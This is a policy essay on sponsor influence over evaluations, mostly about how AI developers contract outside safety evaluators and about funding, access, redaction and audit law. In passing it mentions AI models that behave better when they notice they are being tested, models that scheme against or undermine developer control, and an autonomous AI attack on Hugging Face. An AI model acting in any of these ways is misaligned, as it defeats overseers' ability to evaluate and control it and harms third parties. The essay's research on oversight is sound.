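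The Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires central departments to register each evaluation by the first round of data collection. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation Registry FAQs* lists a planned publication date among the required details. Outsiders can therefore see when a report is late, and OSR, the statistics regulator, has said it will raise delays with departments.

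The exemptions are broad. A department need not register or publish an evaluation that freedom of information law would let it withhold. According to the guidance, the exemptions may cover information intended for future publication and information about government policymaking. In 2015 the Department of Health used a very similar argument when it refused to release a review of ways to reduce sugar consumption, because the evidence was "currently informing future government policy". A department could use these exemptions to keep the most sensitive evaluations off the register.

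In June 2026 the Evaluation Task Force (2026) announced plans to expand the registry and send quarterly data on it to departments' heads of analysis. Comparing planned and actual publication dates would show whether unfavorable reports come out later than favorable ones.

### A procedure for reviewing drafts

The evidence favors letting the sponsor correct mistakes while keeping a record of everything it asks for. This procedure has four parts, some better supported than others.

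| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Written comments | Surveys show that sponsors often ask for changes at this stage. None of the studies above compared written comments with conversations. |
| A log of changes | It would record what the surveys could not measure. None of the studies above tested whether it reduces pressure. |
| A publication date fixed in advance | Kaplan and Irvin's comparison gives indirect support for public commitments, but it concerns registered outcomes, not publication dates. |
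| The sponsor's response printed beside the report | Schmidli and colleagues report that 18 percent of American clients and 12 percent of Swiss clients thought this would help prevent disputes. That is opinion, not a test. |

The contract should set the publication date and give the sponsor a fixed time to comment, such as 30 days. Sedley accepts a short reading period like this if both sides agree to it beforehand. If the sponsor sends no comments by the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish.

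On the day the evaluator sends the draft to the sponsor, they should also file a copy with someone outside the program, such as the organization's governing board. The sponsor then sends all its comments in one document, preferably through a research manager rather than the staff who run the program. For each comment, the evaluator records what the sponsor asked for, what changed and why. In the job-training example, the evaluator would note that they corrected the number of participants after checking the records and refused to delete the earnings result.

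Some sponsors will make requests by phone, so the evaluator should add any request made in a call or meeting to the log and send the sponsor a copy. The evaluator should publish the log with the final report, leaving out personal or legally protected information. If many evaluators did this, researchers could count how often sponsors' comments change a conclusion.

A fixed publication date can also force evaluators to release a report before it is ready. The Troubled Families evaluation had serious data problems, and publishing on the original date might have misled people. The contract can allow an extension if the evaluator asks for one and both sides publish the reason and the new date. A sponsor that merely disagrees with the findings can say so in its response.

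Sedley's inquiry discussed a University of Bristol study that advised against raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. The home secretary and two outside reviewers criticized the first draft for unsupported statements and a biased sample, and in 2007 the Home Office declined to publish the study. The researchers revised it and published it themselves, but the government still raised the age. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change, partly because the government had no strong evidence that it would deter forced marriages. Sedley argued that the Home Office should have published the study with its own criticisms so that readers could judge both.

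## How AI developers engage outside safety evaluators

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a major AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model for dangers, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its users. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping study from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders.

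Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations on their own models. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to assess. The known funding comes mainly from a small number of foundations, companies and governments. The study could count only what evaluators and funders had disclosed, so it may have missed some payments.

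Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, though anyone can test a model once it is on sale. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six of METR's model evaluations from April 2025 to September 2026. METR did five of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The sixth covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, and their developers were not involved.

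### OpenAI's earlier terms

OpenAI described its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers every outside assessor payment, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. The payment never depends on the result, which rules out an outright reward for a favorable report, but an evaluator who wants to test the next model may still hope to please OpenAI.

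Evaluators also need OpenAI's approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidential information and factual errors, but the contract excerpts it published give it more power. Anything an evaluator learns from a model counts as confidential while the model is unreleased. If a finding led OpenAI to cancel a release, the evaluator would need written permission to publish it. The contract's terms are also confidential.

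In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In a note to one of its evaluations, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

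The drug companies in Kasenda and colleagues' study had the same kind of power, and that power was also much easier to document than its use.

Outside advice has sometimes changed OpenAI's work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the model. It changed its procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge how it treated criticism.

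### The case for working inside a developer

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late.

Apollo's first reason is that developers use new models internally, often long before the public gets them, and a model could do serious damage during that time. The second is that the risk also depends on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Testing the finished model cannot reveal these things. The third is that models may notice they are being tested and may then behave better than they otherwise would.

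Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the argument is still a good one. An aid evaluator who saw a project only at its end would have the same difficulty.

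The incident also put pressure on the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

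OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings appear. This delay is reasonable when publication would help an attacker, but it can also mean the public first hears of a problem when OpenAI can already describe it as solved.

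### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture first. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards, and try to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

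Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and earns money by helping other organizations adopt AI. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt some of Accenture's own business. But Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer, so Accenture may have more freedom to criticize than a small evaluator would.

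Losing one contract would probably matter little to Accenture as a whole, because it has many other clients, but it could matter far more to Faculty. Wood and Howes's study of Australian aid suggests looking at the unit that does the work, because reviewers there became stricter when they answered to a different part of the same department.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, whose tests include one that measures models' knowledge of virology, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture fit poorly with that standard.

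#### A published conclusion with redacted evidence

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

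In its November 5 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. METR did so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than removing material without telling readers. However, METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check the part of the work that required the most judgment.

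Even with its redactions, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organizations, each with a different task.

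Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of the agreed access. The two organizations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

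Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Its six-week pilot starts in early December. Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

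#### Less access than Altman promised

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. These limits matter because employees, as Von Arx put it, "help you find your blind spots".

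OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The program does not fulfill that pledge, though it may fulfill the accord.

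#### What OpenAI can withhold

The next table compares three of the autumn agreements, based on the evaluators' own accounts of their terms and, for METR, the terms of its November report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts |
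| Reports | METR publishes its results | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce has editorial control of its report |
| What the developer can withhold | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models that are only used internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

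The terms that Apollo and Transluce describe give OpenAI a veto over some kinds of material, but not over every unfavorable finding. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even though its access includes at least one. Those are the models that outsiders have the most trouble learning about in other ways.

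Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it may also keep a true and embarrassing remark out of the report.

OpenAI's ban on redactions "simply because a finding is unfavorable" is useful but may be hard to enforce. The most damaging evidence about a company's models is often also confidential, so OpenAI could give confidentiality as a valid reason for removing it. Someone who has seen the unredacted report would have to judge whether that was the real reason.

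The full version of Transluce's report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. Picciotto similarly recommended that evaluators at aid organizations report to the board rather than to program managers. This arrangement works only if the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives.

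The new terms let evaluators describe the conditions of their work, while the terms of OpenAI's earlier contract were confidential, according to the 2025 contract excerpts. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will describe its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

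### What the evaluators depend on

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need a fee from Anthropic.

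It does accept a large amount of free model use from the companies. In a statement that Gyges quotes, it also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

#### Gyges's critique

Gyges argues that these ties disqualify METR as a check on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. Gyges also argues that free model use is a form of payment, since it is the main product AI companies sell, and estimates its value in the millions of dollars.

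The argument about donations centers on Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, under its earlier name, funded the research center from which METR split off. Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie. But METR recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected METR to get the money, but admits there is no proof.

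Gyges also raises two objections unrelated to money or friendship. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot end its supervision by the government.

The last objection seems to me the most serious one.

METR could use donations to buy the model use it now gets free, but no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model. Access can therefore work like the renewable contracts described earlier. An evaluator that upsets a developer risks losing future access, even if the developer pays it nothing. Transluce faces the same risk, although it takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. It hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access to give.

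Gyges shows that METR has reasons to be lenient but does not show that it has been lenient. METR has published unfavorable findings about internal monitoring at OpenAI and, earlier, at Anthropic. These reports count against the idea that METR simply protects the companies that give it access, but they cannot show whether an evaluator without ties to those companies would have been more critical.

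#### Commercial ties

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI repeatedly. It contributed to the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and the two have jointly researched how to stop models from scheming. Apollo also promotes its own product, Watcher. If it wants AI developers as customers, it could lose sales as well as access by writing a harsh report.

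Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that OpenAI, the company they are assessing, might make them another offer.

### Evaluators who are alarmed about AI

Some critics worry about the opposite bias, that people who become evaluators because they fear AI may see danger in ambiguous evidence. Bass (2026) says in a post on X that METR, its funders and several groups that warn about AI form one community with a single ideology. Bass also claims that a foundation behind much of this network owns Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, and that METR therefore cannot risk harming the company.

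The post is a polemic, and parts of it are weak. Bass says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which contradicts METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. Bass also gives no example of a METR finding that was wrong.

Psychotherapy research suggests that evaluators' beliefs can affect their results even when they have no money at stake. This could matter for AI safety evaluation because the evaluators most willing to spend months looking for dangerous behavior are probably the most worried about it. METR's mission statement, for example, says that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Many experts share this fear, and it may be correct.

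An evaluator's alarm about AI would not reliably cancel out the effect of its friendships at a developer. Suppose two developers both deserve a risk score of 4 out of 10. An alarmed evaluator adds 2 points to each score, but subtracts 2 from the score of the developer where its friends work. That developer gets an accurate 4, while its competitor gets an unfair 6.

It is also unclear which results an AI developer wants. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI developer wants its safeguards to look strong, but a finding that its model has dangerous abilities may also be good publicity, because it shows how powerful the model is. Bass argues that warnings about AI create publicity for Anthropic's models. A study of bias would therefore have to separate tests of what a model can do from tests of whether the developer can control it.

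### No measured sponsor effect

Nobody appears to have measured a sponsor effect in AI safety evaluation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who pays for the tests, and a natural next step would be to compare how favorable the results were for different funders. This would be difficult with only roughly 166 outside evaluations. If developers had funded half of them, and half of the others had favorable results, a sponsor effect would have to be at least about 21 percentage points for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If developer-funded evaluations had favorable results more often by the same ratio as sponsored studies in the Cochrane review of drugs and devices, the effect would be about 14 points, which is below that threshold.

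The real threshold would be higher, because a few organizations did many of the evaluations and their results are not independent of each other. Evaluators also test for different dangers, and a developer may fix a problem between tests.

A better study would compare evaluations of the same model, as Oostrom did for drug trials. Researchers could give one version of a model to several evaluators, some with developer funding and some without, and ask all of them the same questions. It would be easiest to start with models that anyone can download, because no developer could refuse permission. Such a study would not measure the effect of depending on a developer for access. Measuring that would require a developer to give access to evaluators it had not chosen.

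## Setting the terms of an AI safety evaluation

The parties to a contract for evaluating an AI model must decide much the same things as they would for an aid project: who orders the work, who picks and pays the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, who comments on the draft, what the public gets to read, and whether the evaluator can expect another job. Research from aid, education and health is relevant to most of these choices, but the AI industry differs from those fields in ways that affect contracts.

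The market for AI safety evaluations has very few buyers and very few evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. By comparison, the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat involved 34 audit firms around two cities.

AI developers also control access more tightly than most sponsors can. An aid evaluator who falls out with a ministry can still visit a village, but nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

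Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. A report explaining how to get a model to help design a virus could help a terrorist, and Brundage and colleagues point out that even the test questions can be too sensitive to release. Unlike sellers of reading programs, AI developers therefore have a security reason to redact reports, but they can also use it as an excuse to withhold findings that would be safe to publish.

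Models also change within weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies. By the time an evaluation as long as the one in northern Ghana was finished, almost nobody would still be using the model it tested.

### Who commissions and who selects

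A developer's product team could order the evaluation, much as a country office does in aid, or a board committee could, as a central evaluation unit does. The Australian reform is the best guide to the difference, because ratings fell when a central unit took over the review, even though the same department still paid. A board committee would probably make evaluations stricter too, but the effect could be smaller because a company's board also benefits from a successful release, while the Australian unit's job was to produce credible ratings.

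The developer usually chooses the evaluator as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes and defends this practice. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it writes that outsiders can check the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. Which of these is most useful depends on the model. If its abilities are far below a dangerous level, a few targeted checks may be enough, but a model close to that level may need independent tests too.

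The forum says developers should engage assessors at the time and depth likely to produce the most informative results, and should share only the information necessary. There is a reasonable case for this. The developer knows its model best, few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work, and every extra person with access could leak something.

A developer that chooses the assessor, timing and depth of a safety evaluation can avoid the test most likely to delay a release. For example, it could hire biologists to examine a model whose main danger is hacking, and their report could be accurate but miss that danger. In the LSE survey of British academics, reports were less likely to support the policy they evaluated when the academics had chosen the research questions. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't seem specific to government research.

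The strongest evidence for not letting the sponsor choose the evaluator comes from Gujarat, where a new system assigned auditors at random. How much this would help in AI depends on the number of qualified evaluators. Suppose five organizations can do a job and one of them is lenient. A developer with a free choice can pick the lenient one every time, while a random draw would pick it 20 percent of the time. If only one organization is qualified, a random draw changes nothing, and some specialties may have barely more than one.

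### Who pays

The developer can pay the evaluator directly, a donor or government can pay, or the money can pass through someone who has no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues accept direct payment for less demanding audits, but the payment must not depend on the findings. They also say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on the other side. Some evaluators already have such rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms*, for instance, excludes staff from evaluating an organization in which they have a financial interest.

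Audit firms should also avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 percent limit and seven to meet the 15 percent limit. There may not be that many leading AI developers willing to buy audits, so Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit might have to be higher. An evaluator could also work for companies that use AI, or raise donations as METR does.

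Neither solution removes the evaluator's dependence on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying for evaluations.

#### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that every developer would have to pay into. It would hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. The process would work like this:

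1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified, and for which kinds of work.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that names the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the access they need.
4. A committee under the fund's administrator chooses among the bids. It compares prices only between plans that are technically good enough, and it can rotate the work when several IVOs qualify.
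5. The developer can object if an IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it cannot pick a different one.
6. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

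Parts of this already exist elsewhere. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid for the government's review of their products since 1992. Voluntary funding can leave an overseer dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, but the board still needs Meta to add money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed a similar fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors.

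The Gujarat experiment supports the pooled fund more strongly than it supports any other proposal here. Both schemes pay evaluators centrally and check some of their work, but Kalkar and colleagues replace the random draw with a committee and leave out the bonus for accuracy. The Gujarat researchers thought their rules depended on each other, so a fund that kept only some of them might achieve less.

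A pooled fund could also replace one kind of dependence with another. If it became the only buyer, an evaluator that displeased the committee would have no other client, and anyone who gained influence over the committee could weaken every evaluation at once. Developers and politicians would both have reason to seek that influence. Kalkar and colleagues would give committee members fixed terms, publish the rules for assigning work, and have a public body approve the budget. These precautions are sensible, but most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, so nobody knows how well they would resist pressure. Several of the people who wrote the plan also work for evaluation organizations, which could benefit from such a fund.

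#### Liability insurance instead of hired auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers evaluate AI developers. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance for harm their systems cause to others. An insurer would lose money on claims if it judged a developer too leniently, and would lose the customer if it judged too harshly. The insurer could hire the same specialists an auditor would, and refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem.

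The government would need little AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Policies would cover the whole company for a year at a time. A large new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment.

Weil's evidence is mostly historical. Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. A post from the Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighborhood gains from fire precautions that individual homeowners undervalue. None of the aid, education or health studies looked at evaluations commissioned by insurers. The closest comparison is the finance study of two rating agencies, which suggested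 that dependence on fees may affect judgment.

Insurance works least well for catastrophes, which are safety evaluators' main worry. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and it has almost no financial reason to look for the danger. Weil acknowledges this problem and would add public oversight of extreme risks, a requirement that insurers disclose their assessments, and liability for false ones. He also suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them.

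Insurers may not want the job anyway. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG and other large insurers have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such claims. This objection applies mainly to businesses that use AI, though, and a handful of developers would be easier to inspect.

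### Scope and access

A sponsor can limit an evaluation to a few tests of a finished model or give the evaluator access to its training records, internal systems and staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
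|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of tests on one system, and the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment, or dangerous abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, based mainly on direct evidence | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs, or problems outside the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full information on all the company's activities over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
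| AAL-4 | Checks on computer hardware, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might also confirm that the company had followed its own rules for approving the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

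The levels are useful because "independently tested" can mean many different things. But a high level could give false reassurance about independence, since the audited company can still pay the auditor at AAL-2. The money must come from someone else only at AAL-3 and above. Deeper access also gives the evaluator more to lose, as it did for the criminologists who worked with the police in Canberra.

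Company-sponsored drug trials scored well on standard quality checks but still favored the sponsor, partly because companies chose which drugs to compare. An AI audit could likewise be thorough but test for the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Apollo Research wants outsiders to study the whole training process, including earlier versions of the model and the rewards used to train it.

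#### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluation organizations including METR, Transluce and SecureBio founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The first, AEF-1, sets baseline terms for contracts with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, it emphasizes independence, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and calls for payment that doesn't depend on the findings. They also cite AEF-1 when they argue that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods and that contracts should spell out how evaluators may use their access.

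In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. It sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

- **Independence.** The developer does not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control.
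- **Different viewpoints.** Each developer takes in several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can explain their methods, their access and the terms of their work. They can speak directly to the company's board. Any redactions follow a time limit and protect only specified interests, such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
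- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer cannot punish evaluators for unflattering findings by suing them, and their funding continues.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to employees one-on-one.

The 2026 agreements meet these conditions unevenly. Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic, which seems to conflict with the condition on other business. Apollo's list of approved employees at OpenAI falls short of the access the letter asks for.

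The letter says much more about how to treat evaluators than about who should choose them. A developer could accept all five conditions and still invite only the organizations it expected to be sympathetic. A funding guarantee also wouldn't help an evaluator whose access the developer quietly declined to renew. The forum says its conditions should be standardized and enforced, but for now developers decide whether to follow them. Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that embedding evaluators makes it seem normal for developers to set the terms of their own evaluation.

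### Comments on drafts and publication

A developer can have the right to approve a report, to comment on it for a fixed period, or to remove certain kinds of information. The surveys of program evaluators suggest that sponsors often ask for more than factual corrections, and AI developers probably will too. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct errors and supply missing context at set points, and would record its comments and the auditor's answers. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company fix a problem and have the evaluator retest the system, but would keep any unresolved dispute visible in the record.

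Redaction is harder to handle because outsiders cannot check whether the reason for it was genuine. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the oversight body and the company, and giving the public a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A trusted outsider can also compare the full and public versions. METR has done this with a developer's safety document, which allowed it to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

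Withheld access can also make a report more favorable than it should be. If a developer refuses to provide training records, the evaluator may find fewer problems to report. Kalkar and colleagues would allow "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already have rules for this situation.

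The lesson from unpublished drug trials applies well to AI evaluations, so a public register could list each evaluation before testing starts. An entry might reveal an unreleased model, so the register could keep entries sealed until a set date. Each entry should be unsealed on that date even if the developer cancels the release, because other developers probably need to know about a finding serious enough to stop a model.

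### Renewal and model updates

A single evaluation soon goes out of date, but an evaluator who returns for every new model has a growing interest in staying on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators state which version and safeguards each conclusion covers, and that the conclusion expire after an important change. Slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automatic monitoring would catch smaller changes in the model's behavior. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as important.

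A fixed term with no renewal suits AI safety evaluation better than a contract for each release. The evaluator could follow a model through its updates without having to win the contract again every two months. There is very little evidence on renewal among program evaluators, and rotating auditors achieved little in Gujarat while plants could choose the next one. Fixed terms would also require more evaluators, who are scarce. If each one served for two years and then could not work for that developer for four, the developer would need at least three qualified evaluators in every specialty.

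### What the law requires

Illinois has the first American law that requires AI developers to get an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the act and have adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models.

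The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one the governor signed, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under this version, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require it to read them on the company's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

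The engrossed text mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor therefore checks the company largely against rules the company wrote, similar to how the education companies chose their own tests. The penalties are also small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

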